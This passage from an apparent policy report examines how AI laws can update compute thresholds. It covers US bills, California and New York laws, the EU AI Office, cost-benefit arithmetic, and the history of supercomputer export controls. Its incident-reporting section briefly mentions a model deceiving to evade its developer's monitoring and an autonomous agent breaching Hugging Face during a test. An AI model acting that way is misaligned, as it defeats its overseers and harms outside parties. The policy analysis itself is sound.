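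The 2024 bill would also let the Administrator skip the usual 60-day wait for major rules when necessary to reduce or contain a major security risk, though Congress could still reject the rule afterwards. An agency ordinarily can't reissue a rejected rule in substantially the same form, but the bill would treat a rule as different if it changed one material threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If Congress rejected a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the Administrator could reissue the rule with a threshold of 8 × 10^23. At the standard rate of threefold efficiency gains per year, 20% is about two months of progress. Zvi, who defends most of the bill, would delete this provision.

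For many posts, the agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150% of base pay. Its senior officials could not own AI-related stocks or have worked for a frontier developer in the previous three years. After leaving, they could not lobby for three years and could accept only "reasonable compensation". The bill also creates a Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, apparently as a check on an Administrator who isn't cautious enough.

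### The 2025 version

The Center replaced this bill with the Responsible AI Act in April 2025. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, called the new version more "Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. A developer would need independent auditors to confirm that its model had adequate safeguards against catastrophe (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

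The government office would be small, but it would need people who could recognise a poor audit. Green-Lowe therefore kept special powers to recruit technical experts and pay them salaries that weren't "woefully below market". A separate team would track trends in AI hardware and software and advise the rest of the government. It could supply much of the evidence for new thresholds, since the government has no list of the country's data centres.

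The 2025 bill exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. This keeps the number of regulated companies very low, but like any fixed dollar threshold, it will miss dangerous models once they become cheap to train. A company could also argue that Section 6 doesn't let the agency lower the figure, because a dollar amount isn't a "technical threshold".

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) calls the bill "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress but close to the minimum needed for safety. The Center hoped that congressional offices would adopt at least parts of it. Green-Lowe reports that three offices had accepted the Center's edits to other bills, but none of those bills passed. The edits included stronger powers for a safety office and rules to keep its officials financially independent. The Center has since run out of money and stopped most of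 its work.

Arnold and Bernardo warned in April 2025 that California's legislators would probably leave updating mechanisms out of AI bills unless somebody championed them. A few months later, the legislature removed the Attorney General's power to update the definitions in SB 53.

### Can a bill update its own methods?

In an online exchange, a critic told Green-Lowe that the Center's legislation was not future-proof because its definition of a frontier model was too prescriptive and relied on 10^26 operations in some cases. The critic said this definition might at first capture many models it wasn't meant for and later, after gains in efficiency, miss the dangerous ones. The critic wanted Congress to write broad definitions and leave the technical details to the executive.

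Green-Lowe answered that Section 6 already did this. He said that letting an agency modify all the technical definitions in a statute was unusual, and that the Center had done so because today's methods might be outdated in two years and irrelevant in five. He also pointed to the Deputy Administrator for Standards and asked for suggestions.

Green-Lowe was right that the legislation let the executive update the definitions, but Section 6 is less clear than his description. It gives the Administrator power over "technical thresholds", and then refers to them as "these definitions". A court that read "thresholds" narrowly might let the agency change a compute figure but not replace compute with another measure. A drafter should add an express power to replace the measure, to avoid repeating the failure of the supercomputer export controls.

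The critic also objected that the methods of governance might become outdated, and Section 6 answers that objection less well. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments Zvi published, gave the example that developers may learn to train a frontier model on ordinary computers around the world, without collecting specialised chips in one place. There would then be no cluster for the bill's hardware monitoring to detect, however often the agency redefined a "major AI hardware cluster". Zvi expects such training to remain inefficient for some time.

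Another participant replied that Congress could then pass a new law, and that no one writing a bill can foresee everything. This is a fair defence of the Center, which had moved from government permits towards private audits within a year, although for political reasons. An updating power can keep a regulatory method working for longer, but replacing the method is a political choice that legislators will probably want to make themselves.

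### What an updater needs

Arnold and Bernardo, who speak for themselves and not for the Institute for Law & AI, identify three barriers to effective updating. Companies fear large or unpredictable changes that upset their plans. Legislators fear that an agency will overreach by using a law about extreme risks to regulate everyday chatbots, or by multiplying the number of covered models by a hundred or more. The agency may also lack the staff or knowledge to choose a good definition.

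A fixed timetable can make updates more predictable, especially if the statute sets out the procedure and gives companies notice and a chance to comment. But with a timetable alone, the agency would have to wait for the next review even if an important change came just after the last one. Arnold and Bernardo therefore want the agency to have enough capacity to make quick updates between reviews.

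To guard against overreach, they recommend a purpose clause, which limits the aims an agency may pursue when it changes a definition. One of their examples would allow updates to cover only models that are the most advanced to date in some domain, or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. Upstart, the cheap but dangerous model in the earlier comparison, is well behind the frontier, so it could qualify only under the second condition. The July 2025 version of SB 53 had no such condition and would have excluded Upstart's developer.

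A purpose clause can also direct the agency to exempt models that it is confident pose little or no risk. The statute can require stronger evidence for sensitive categories. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that a law might generally exempt open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, but let the regulator impose a narrow restriction after showing that these models materially add to a specific risk and that milder restrictions would not be enough.

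Overcoming the third barrier, a lack of capacity, takes money, data and access to outside experts. The Center's 2024 bill is strongest on capacity, because of its pay rules and its Deputy Administrator for Standards. It is weaker on overreach, because its purpose of protecting against "major security risks" doesn't stop the agency from covering thousands of harmless models as a precaution.

### Three existing offices

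The EU's AI Office has the clearest legal position of the offices now operating. It can demand information from developers and consult the Act's scientific panel. But its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, about one for every two models that Kumar and Manning expect to be above the EU's threshold by the end of 2026. Checking individual models leaves the unit little time to work out what the threshold should be. More staff would not be enough to produce a new threshold, because the Commission has to make that decision.

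The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models but has a weaker legal basis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it within his department, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. No statute protects it, so a later secretary could presumably reorganise or close it.

The Great American AI Act draft would have established CAISI in law and authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, as the Office of Rep. Trahan explains. CAISI could also have charged fees to large developers and verifiers, and paid critical technical experts above the normal federal pay scale. If, for illustration, half of the annual $100 million went to staff costing $250,000 each, CAISI could employ 200 people, more than five times as many as the EU's evaluation unit. But authorisation alone doesn't provide the money, which Congress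 would still have to appropriate.

LawAI calls the role the draft planned for CAISI "quasi-regulatory". The draft would have moved CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research and standards body, and put it in charge of the transparency rules and of licensing verifiers. This would have given CAISI much better information about frontier models, but its director could only have advised Congress on the definitions.

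New York's legislature put the new office inside a department that mainly supervises banks and insurers. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the department will charge fees and handle enforcement. The department already has experience supervising powerful companies, and the fees may make the office less dependent on the state budget. It will still have to find people who understand how developers train models. Nobody can judge its capacity yet, since the law doesn't take effect until January 2027.

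None of the three offices can change its own law's compute threshold. The legislators gave them technical work but kept the decision for the Commission, Congress or themselves. This guards against overreach, but it also means an office's research can be excellent and still have no effect. Requiring the decision-maker to publish a response to the office's advice within a few months would at least make inaction visible.

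### A new agency or part of an old one?

Zvi asked someone with experience getting political work done to read the Center's 2024 bill. The reader found it professionally drafted but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake, because an existing one would already have the managers, enforcement staff and administrative systems that a new one would have to build before it could do much. Zvi replied that a new agency might move faster, develop its own culture and attract better people, but left the question open.

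An existing agency could start sooner, which is a strong argument for using one. Under the 2024 bill, deployment requirements for the most dangerous models could take 30 months. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 16-fold at the standard rate. A new agency that spent its first year finding offices and hiring lawyers would start with thresholds that were already out of date.

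An existing department has other work, which its leaders may care about more. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Biometric Update describes, would put its testing programme inside the Department of Energy. That department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has scientists and secure facilities, but it also has many other programmes to fund. A separate body would avoid this competition, but Congress has to be willing to create it. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. It came before Congress in December 2024 and is now defunct.

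The plan for CAISI is a sensible compromise. It would keep the staff who already test models and give them a separate budget, their own hiring rules and more independence from the rest of the department. Congress could give CAISI the power to change thresholds without creating a new agency. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI also wants to strengthen CAISI, but its plan would preempt state laws as well.

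### Private verifiers and California's SB 813

Governments struggle to match the salaries of AI companies, so some lawmakers would leave part of the technical work to private independent verification organisations. King, who supports the FRONTIER Act, expects it to create a market that attracts former AI company engineers and insurance industry veterans.

California legislators considered a version of this idea in 2026. The January version of the bill would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission and included provisions on verifiers, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The bill's official source was an organisation called Fathom. The commission was still the subject of the bill at a hearing on July 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). By then, the Senate had passed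 the bill 31 to 7.

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9. Its final title, given in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), refers only to independent verification organisations, so the legislature had apparently dropped the commission. According to CIO Dive, the law sets out how these organisations can assess AI models and systems for compliance with state law. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Office of Sen. McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country. There is no record to judge yet, because most California laws signed in 2026 take effect on January 1, 2027, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

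Verifiers can replace an outdated test faster than an agency can finish a rulemaking, but they can't decide which models the law covers. A verifier in California may find a better way to measure whether a model helps with biological weapons, but SB 53's threshold will still be 10^26 operations until the legislature changes it. King accepts that some of the FRONTIER Act's wording depends on current model sizes and training costs, but says Congress could later rewrite those passages without breaking the rest of the system. It could, but it might take years, and in the meantime the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds.

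The loss of the proposed commission may therefore matter. A public standards body could have compared the verifiers' results and recommended changes to the law. Verifiers will learn which of the models they examine are harmless, which is useful evidence for raising a threshold. They will learn much less about dangerous models below the threshold, because the developers of those models have no duty to hire verifiers.

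Verifiers also depend on developers for business and access. Green-Lowe observes that most voluntary evaluations use preview or prototype models that lack some of the final product's abilities, and that many are rushed or incomplete. The evaluator has little bargaining power because the company can do without an audit. The law can make audits mandatory, but a company that can choose its verifier may still look for a lenient one. The Center's 2025 bill addresses this by letting a government office reject an inadequate audit and block the model's release. The office would then need experts as good as the auditors, so private verification reduces how many officials a government needs more than how skilled they must be.

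### Capture and political control

An agency becomes captured when it serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. A captured updater could keep a threshold too high, or write a test that only the established companies can easily pass. AI companies have the money to try to capture an updater. Green-Lowe notes that Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the Civil Division of California's Department of Justice had $20 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Developers know more than anyone about training frontier models, so an updater should listen to them, but it needs staff who can check what they say.

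To keep industry from capturing the agency, the Center's 2024 bill would bar people from senior posts for three years after they leave a frontier developer. Zvi worries about officials moving between the agency and industry but also suspects that these rules are too harsh. AI changes so fast that the three-year rule would deprive the agency of valuable recent expertise. A former employee appointed in December 2026 would have to have left by December 2023, nine months before the first reasoning models appeared. The agency could still hire more recent employees for junior posts, and a ban on owning AI stocks would deprive it of much less expertise.

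Politicians may also misuse the agency. Under the 2024 bill, officials scoring a permit application would consider the applicant's reputation and willingness to carry out its safety plans. Zvi sees good reasons to consider both, but warns that a hostile administration could use them to deny a permit to Elon Musk or to shut out newcomers. Robins thought the bill relied heavily on top officials who embraced its purpose, but he doubted that any framework could adapt to such large unknowns without powers broad enough to risk overreach.

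Politicians can also control AI releases without a statute. ARI reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A law with published criteria and a duty to give reasons would leave officials less freedom than this, even if it let them change the thresholds.

General thresholds are harder to abuse than individual permits, because they apply to every company. But a general rule can still single out one company when so few are at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that only xAI and Anthropic had trained models above 10^26 FLOP by mid-2025, and that Anthropic's largest used 1.5 × 10^26. An official who raised the threshold to 2 × 10^26 would have exempted Anthropic and left xAI as the only company covered. Notice-and-comment rulemaking would have given xAI a chance to object and a record to use in court, which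 is a good reason to keep the procedure even though it is slow.

These safeguards mostly help companies, which can afford lawyers. The public has no similar way to challenge an Administrator who leaves a threshold too high, and the Center's Deputy Administrator for Public Interest seems meant to provide one. Robins liked the idea of a second official with legal standing to contest the Administrator's lack of caution. But he noted that confidentiality rules could stop the deputy, and evidence about a dangerous model will often include a developer's trade secrets. A drafter could let the deputy show such evidence to a judge in private.

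## How can a law correct both kinds of error?

The yearly review in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill could only make the rules stricter, because the Administrator would not have to consider whether a threshold was still necessary. Zvi objected, arguing that the agency should check whether thresholds were both adequate and necessary, and correct any that no longer made sense.

The Administrator might still be able to relax a threshold under the general power in Section 6, but would have no duty to consider doing so. If the agency made a definition or scoring criterion stricter, a court could weaken or set aside the new rule only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risks, or that the Administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. Zvi doesn't love this clause but finds the two exceptions reasonable. The first exception would rarely help a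 company, because testers can seldom prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

The FRONTIER Act has the opposite flaw, since its Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds.

### Who notices a mistake?

Regulated companies complain about over-regulation, but people endangered by a model the law doesn't cover seldom know they have reason to complain. Legislators can foresee this problem without addressing it. In a bill on frontier models, the Illinois General Assembly included a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may be needed then. Someone would first have to notice that these models had become that dangerous.

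Complaints don't reveal all the harm done by over-regulation either. If a start-up abandons a useful model because of the paperwork, its would-be customers never learn what they missed. A regulator who relies on complaints will hear mostly about existing companies' compliance costs.

### What each error costs

Covering a model is worthwhile if the harm that the legal duty prevents is greater than the cost of complying with it:

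p × L × e > C

Here p is the chance that the model causes severe harm in a given year, L is the loss if it does, e is the share of that harm the duty averts, and C is the yearly cost of compliance. Suppose L is $1 billion, e is 0.2 and C is $2 million. The duty pays for itself if p is above 1%, because 1% × $1 billion × 0.2 = $2 million. These figures are illustrative, although the FRONTIER Act does treat a harm as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

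The break-even probability changes a lot if any of the other figures changes:

| Change | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Compliance costs $200,000 | 0.1% |
| Compliance costs $20 million | 10% |
| The loss is $100 million | 10% |
| The loss is $100 billion | 0.01% |
| The duty averts 2% of the harm | 10% |
| The duty averts 50% of the harm | 0.4% |

With the original figures, covering a harmless model wastes $2 million. Failing to cover a model with a 10% chance of causing severe harm saves $2 million but loses $20 million in avoidable harm. The net loss of $18 million equals the cost of covering nine harmless models.

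Over-regulation errors can still cost more in total, because there may be many more of them. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2026. If one of them has a 10% chance of causing severe harm and the rest are harmless, covering them all costs $154 million and averts only $20 million of expected harm. If a regulator instead gives every model a $100,000 test first and imposes the full duty only on the dangerous one, the total cost falls to $9.7 million. A test with only a 50% chance of catching the dangerous model would still be slightly better than doing nothing.

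In this calculation, a certain loss of $10 million counts the same as a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. But a company can recover from wasted paperwork, while nobody can undo a death or recall a model that thousands of people have copied. A government may therefore reasonably pay more than the expected loss to prevent irreversible harm.

Compliance costs also leave out lost innovation. If a duty delays a model by 30 days and the model is worth $1 million a day to its users, the delay adds $30 million. This brings the first-year cost to $32 million and raises the break-even probability to 16%.

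The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows p. If experts put it anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, the formula can't settle whether to cover the model. It may then be worth requiring tests and reports to learn more about the risk before imposing anything more expensive. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar problem. It treats a developer's safeguards as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so somebody has to estimate both.

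### Reviews in both directions

A law could address Zvi's objection by requiring the agency to decide at each review whether the threshold is too low, too high or based on the wrong measure, and by letting it act on any of these conclusions. Arnold and Bernardo warn that it is "entirely plausible" for a threshold to err in both directions at once. In that case, the agency needs capability tests or exemptions for individual models as well as a new threshold.

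A two-sided review needs evidence from both sides of the threshold. Developers of covered models supply some of it in their reports, but the agency has to gather the rest itself. It could test a few uncovered models each year, chosen partly at random. The 2024 bill's monthly tests of medium-concern models would have produced useful evidence for such a review.

The agency should also publish its reasons when it changes nothing. The FRONTIER Act's decisions, made every two years, would come with reasons, but these could explain why no increase is needed without mentioning dangerous models below the threshold. The 2024 bill would instead have required reasons for leniency, as its agency would have had to explain why it had left out any item on the bill's list for permit applications. Having to explain why a threshold should be neither higher nor lower would address both errors, although an agency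 could still copy last year's explanation. Requiring it to name the models it tested would make that harder.

### Fast-track exemptions

A company with an obviously harmless system shouldn't have to wait for the next review. The 2024 bill reduces over-regulation errors by offering such companies a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples of suitable systems include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators.

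The Center for AI Policy relied on this feature in its *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, a reply to Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who had attacked the bill. It wrote that the bill explicitly exempts benign systems such as weather forecasting models. Zvi reads the bill as still requiring the developers of these systems to fill in the form, but he considers two pages a small burden.

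Zvi likes the end of the list less than the start, because he thinks an image generator can do frightening things. He mainly objects that the bill sorts systems by what their developers use them for, when the danger comes from what they can do. If a company adapts a powerful general model to recommend films, the model can still do much more than that. Zvi sees the argument for leaving such a company alone, but he wants safeguards against abuse.

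Robins, the reader who commented on the bill for Zvi, worried about models that acquire broad abilities while training for a narrow task. For example, a model trained to predict supply and demand might do best by learning to forecast events all over the world. A fast track based on purpose would then under-regulate that model. Applicants should therefore have to include evidence on the form that the system can't do much else, and the agency should check a random sample.

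Who grants the exemption also matters. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, at first let developers determine in advance whether their own models qualified for a "limited duty exemption". A California Assembly committee later proposed removing the exemption. Self-certification is fast, but it relies on the judgement of the company that benefits.

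Arnold and Bernardo suggest letting a regulator or an independent party exempt a model later, for example after months of use in which it has not materially contributed to a particular risk. The exemption could be permanent or temporary, and a temporary one is safer for a model whose developer keeps improving it. The EU's rebuttal procedure is a similar but stricter exemption. The EU can also designate models below the threshold, which corrects the opposite error of leaving out a risky model.

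### Temporary tightening

A law can correct an under-regulation error quickly by letting officials act before they have all the evidence, as long as their decision expires. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict an individual frontier model on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but this provisional order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and lapse after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

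The developer could request a hearing within ten days of the provisional order, and the Secretary would then have to show that adequate evidence supports it. The Secretary couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts. By contrast, the 2024 model bill would have let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year before needing Congress's approval. A mistaken restriction could have lasted about eight times as long as under a provisional order before anyone had to confirm it.

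The same method could work for thresholds. If an agency discovered a dangerous model just below the compute threshold, it could lower the threshold at once for eighteen months while it carried out an ordinary rulemaking on a permanent change. If it didn't finish in time, the old threshold would return. If the temporary threshold covered fifty harmless models, the mistake would cost $150 million in the illustrative calculation, but it would end when the temporary threshold expired.

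### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. It limits over-regulation when the expiring provision is a duty on developers, and under-regulation when it is an exemption or a ban on state laws. The Great American AI Act draft would have ended both its duties and its preemption of state laws after three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

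Supporters of a fixed period see it as time to learn. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute, proposed a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary AI rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said at an event in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He thinks three years is too long to stop states from responding to new risks.

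Letting a whole statute expire on a set date is risky because a legislature can fail to renew a law that most of its members support. It is safer to let only the threshold expire and have a fallback figure replace it. The fallback figure matters more than the expiry date because it affects whether developers want the agency to act. If a threshold of 10^26 operations fell to 3 × 10^25 after two years unless the agency set another figure, developers would have a strong reason to press for a decision and supply evidence. If the threshold instead rose automatically, they would gain from delay.

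### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from penalties or lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. It reduces over-regulation errors by making clear how much a developer has to do. It can also help uncover under-regulation errors if the company has to disclose useful information in return. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis that would have protected developers from lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods.

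A safe harbour can become outdated just as a threshold can. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. A verifier that followed all the applicable rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct, even if those rules ignored a new danger. If the verifier later lost its licence for using obsolete methods, someone harmed by a model it had already assessed would still have no claim against it. Making the protection expire unless the agency confirmed that its conditions were still adequate would reduce this risk.

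Legislators could also use a safe harbour to find dangerous models below the threshold. If a small developer voluntarily reported a worrying test result, the law could give it time to fix the problem before any penalties applied. This would weaken the incentive, described by Ball and Ramakrishnan, to avoid testing for dangers.

### Incident reports as evidence

Reports of accidents and near misses can show that a threshold is too high. Similarly, the New York State Legislature said the reporting duties in its RAISE Act are meant to help the government notice when models develop abilities that may threaten the public. The FRONTIER Act's reportable incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control, and deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring.

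The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence that a threshold is too low. If fifty models each have an independent 1% chance of causing severe harm in a year, there is a 61% chance that none will. An agency would need about 300 model-years without severe harm to be 95% confident that the average risk was below 1%. It should therefore look at near misses and test results as well as accidents before it relaxes a rule.

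A law's definition of an incident can also exclude the most useful evidence. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order them to slow or shut down a system. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

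Companies below a threshold usually have no duty to report at all, so the agency needs other sources of information. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public, including company employees, use its confidential reporting channel. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections that were in their earlier draft. Without them, an employee could lose their job for reporting a dangerous model.

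### Should tightening be easier than loosening?

People who fear catastrophic harm often want a law that is quick to tighten and slow to loosen. Their main argument, which appears in the 2024 bill, is that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. Jason Green-Lowe made a similar case for the 2025 version, saying in the Center for AI Policy's announcement that it was unreasonable to bet the world's future on every frontier developer always being perfectly responsible.

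Zvi applies this reasoning to permits. Under the 2024 bill, a company refused a permit could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Criminal defendants get such chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. For powerful AI models, Zvi thinks the worse mistake is to wrongly let someone train or release one, so he would give companies an easier test but fewer attempts to pass it. Robins likewise praised the parts of the bill that make a permit less likely when there is a dispute.

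Chilson called the 2024 bill the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his policy career. He objected most to its rulemaking section, which he saw as an attempt to avoid any check from Congress or the courts. He thought the agency would be democratically unaccountable. Zvi agrees with him about the clause on reissuing rejected rules.

Loosening a rule slowly also costs money. Suppose a threshold wrongly covers fifty harmless models, at a cost of $2 million each per year. Correcting it in eighteen months instead of three months costs an extra $125 million. The longer procedure might stop the agency from mistakenly releasing from the rules a model with a 10% chance of causing severe harm. If the harm is $1 billion, that mistake costs only $18 million over a year, so the extra caution isn't worthwhile. If the harm is $100 billion, the mistake costs about $2 billion, and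 the extra caution is worthwhile if it has more than about a 6% chance of preventing the mistake. The two sides therefore disagree partly about procedure and partly about how bad an AI catastrophe could be.

Tightening a rule quickly is easier to defend than loosening one slowly, provided the stricter rule expires unless the agency confirms it. Without that condition, legislators who fear overreach may refuse to give the agency any power to update the law. Even a legislature that wants rules to loosen slowly should require the agency to consider loosening them, as Zvi proposed, and should keep a fast track for individual harmless systems.

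The FRONTIER Act may divide the two kinds of correction between the federal and state governments. On November 19, Representative Trahan published a revised summary of the bill, under which its ban on state duties would not apply to state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ten days later, the sponsors had not released the new text. If the increase-only clause stays in the bill, federal officials could correct over-regulation in the federal law, and states could correct under-regulation by passing statutes with lower thresholds.

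## What happened when other laws updated technical thresholds?

America's supercomputer export controls had a threshold much like today's compute thresholds. From the early 1990s, a company needed a licence from the Commerce Department to export a computer above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The government feared that buyers in countries such as China and Russia would use fast machines to design nuclear weapons.

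### A thousandfold increase in ten years

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the limit from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 in 2002. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) gives exact dates for some of the later changes. In the table, the first two rows show the general definition of a high-performance computer, and the others show the limits for China, Russia and similar destinations:

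| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Fully in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | 1992 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1994 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 | January 1996 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 28, 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 20, 2001 |
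| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 5, 2002 |

The limit roughly doubled each year on average, but irregularly. Officials did not change it for three and a half years after January 1996, then announced five increases in two and a half years. *Export Controls*, Westin's (2001) Senate testimony for GAO, reported that by early 2001 a new personal computer with a Pentium 4 chip ran at about 4,000 MTOPS. That was twice the 1996 limit for military buyers.

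The Commerce Department tried to set the limit just above what a dangerous buyer could already get elsewhere, which is a different aim from keeping dangerous machines out of the wrong hands. Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 MTOPS figure was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control, not on military uses. Yet a 2001 Energy Department study had concluded that machines with an effective performance of only 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers.

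The officials had a reasonable defence. If a buyer can link many small, unrestricted computers into one powerful cluster, a low limit on single machines mostly creates paperwork.

### The waiting period

Congress wanted more control after exporters shipped powerful computers to China and Russia without licences, including 17 to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Under the defence authorisation act for 1998, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The president could raise this notification level, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

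The wait applied to the notification level, while the president could raise the licensing limit at once, so the two soon no longer matched. President Clinton announced the increase to 85,000 MTOPS on January 10, 2001. The previous notification level of 28,000 MTOPS did not take effect until seven weeks later, and it lasted 20 days.

The lower notification level was useful while it existed. Between February 1998 and September 2000, exporters sent 3,764 completed notifications, and the Commerce Department asked for a licence application in 204 cases. Westin reports that 165 of these didn't lead to an approved licence, sometimes because of concerns about the buyer and sometimes because of missing information. The government approved the other 39 with conditions. In 2001 it set both levels at 85,000, so it no longer received notifications about machines just below the licensing limit. An AI law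 could likewise require a short report at a level well below the threshold for its heavier duties.

### What the auditors found

The 1998 act required each justification to cover the foreign availability of the newly released machines, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO checked the justifications and repeatedly found them inadequate.

The 1996 increase came before this requirement and relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers up to about 7,000 MTOPS would soon be uncontrollable. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence in the study for this conclusion. Officials also couldn't explain why they had chosen a 2,000 MTOPS threshold for military buyers, when the study considered machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS already uncontrollable. Export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.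 Two and a half years after the change, the Energy Department finished its study of how other countries could use the newly released machines in nuclear programmes.

The president's report on the January 2001 increase covered availability but not the other two subjects. Computers below the new limit could run all but 4 of the 194 militarily significant applications that a government-sponsored study had identified in 1998. The officials used this study to write the report but left out how many of the applications these computers could run.

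The 2002 increase had the weakest basis. The president's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year, and it named ten companies. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that when GAO staff contacted the companies, only Unisys was making such a server. The prediction had come from the computer industry, whose lobby group had started the review with a letter asking for a higher limit. Commerce officials did no formal study of foreign availability because industry "had made its case informally" and, according to senior officials, the department lacked the resources.

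Waiting another year would have done little harm. In 2001 the department received only 16 licence applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved all but one.

The State Department accepted some of GAO's criticism but still thought that clustering had made the controls unworkable. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had also called the system ineffective for this reason. But a Defense Department study of October 2001 found that clusters didn't match the overall performance of the best single machines, so the question was still open when the president raised the limit. Raising it may have been right, even though the evidence for how far and when to raise it was poor.

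The United States also acted before its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries at the time, through which it coordinates such controls. The group's shared limit was still 28,000. Members agreed in December 2002 to raise it to 190,000, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced the matching American rule a year later.

### Ten years to replace a bad measure

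The Stanford study concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor measure for export controls, but the government kept using it until 2006, partly because Congress had written it into the 1998 act. In January 2001 President Clinton recommended repealing the provisions that required it, but in May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207.

The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that only a new statute could replace the performance measure. But in February 2006 the Bush administration sent Congress a report under the existing procedure for adjusting the limit, and in April it switched to a new formula, apparently without a new statute. The 1998 act let the president adjust a performance level, and the administration treated this as enough authority to change how officials measured performance. If an AI law doesn't expressly allow changes to the measure, a future agency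 might not read its powers so broadly, or a court might reject that reading.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula treated machines built from cheap, common chips as equal to specialised vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more for national security. The new formula counts only high-precision calculations and multiplies a vector processor's peak speed by 0.9 and any other processor's by 0.3. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which a vector machine reached at a peak of about 0.83 trillion and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion.

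While rewriting the regulations, officials found a clause they had "repeatedly overlooked". It exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a requirement to notify Congress of certain sales. The main limit had risen so far that the exemption no longer covered any controlled computer. Anyone who updates an AI threshold will need a list of every provision that depends on it.

Even a better measure needed updating. The Wassenaar members agreed on a higher limit in December 2009, but the president's report didn't reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

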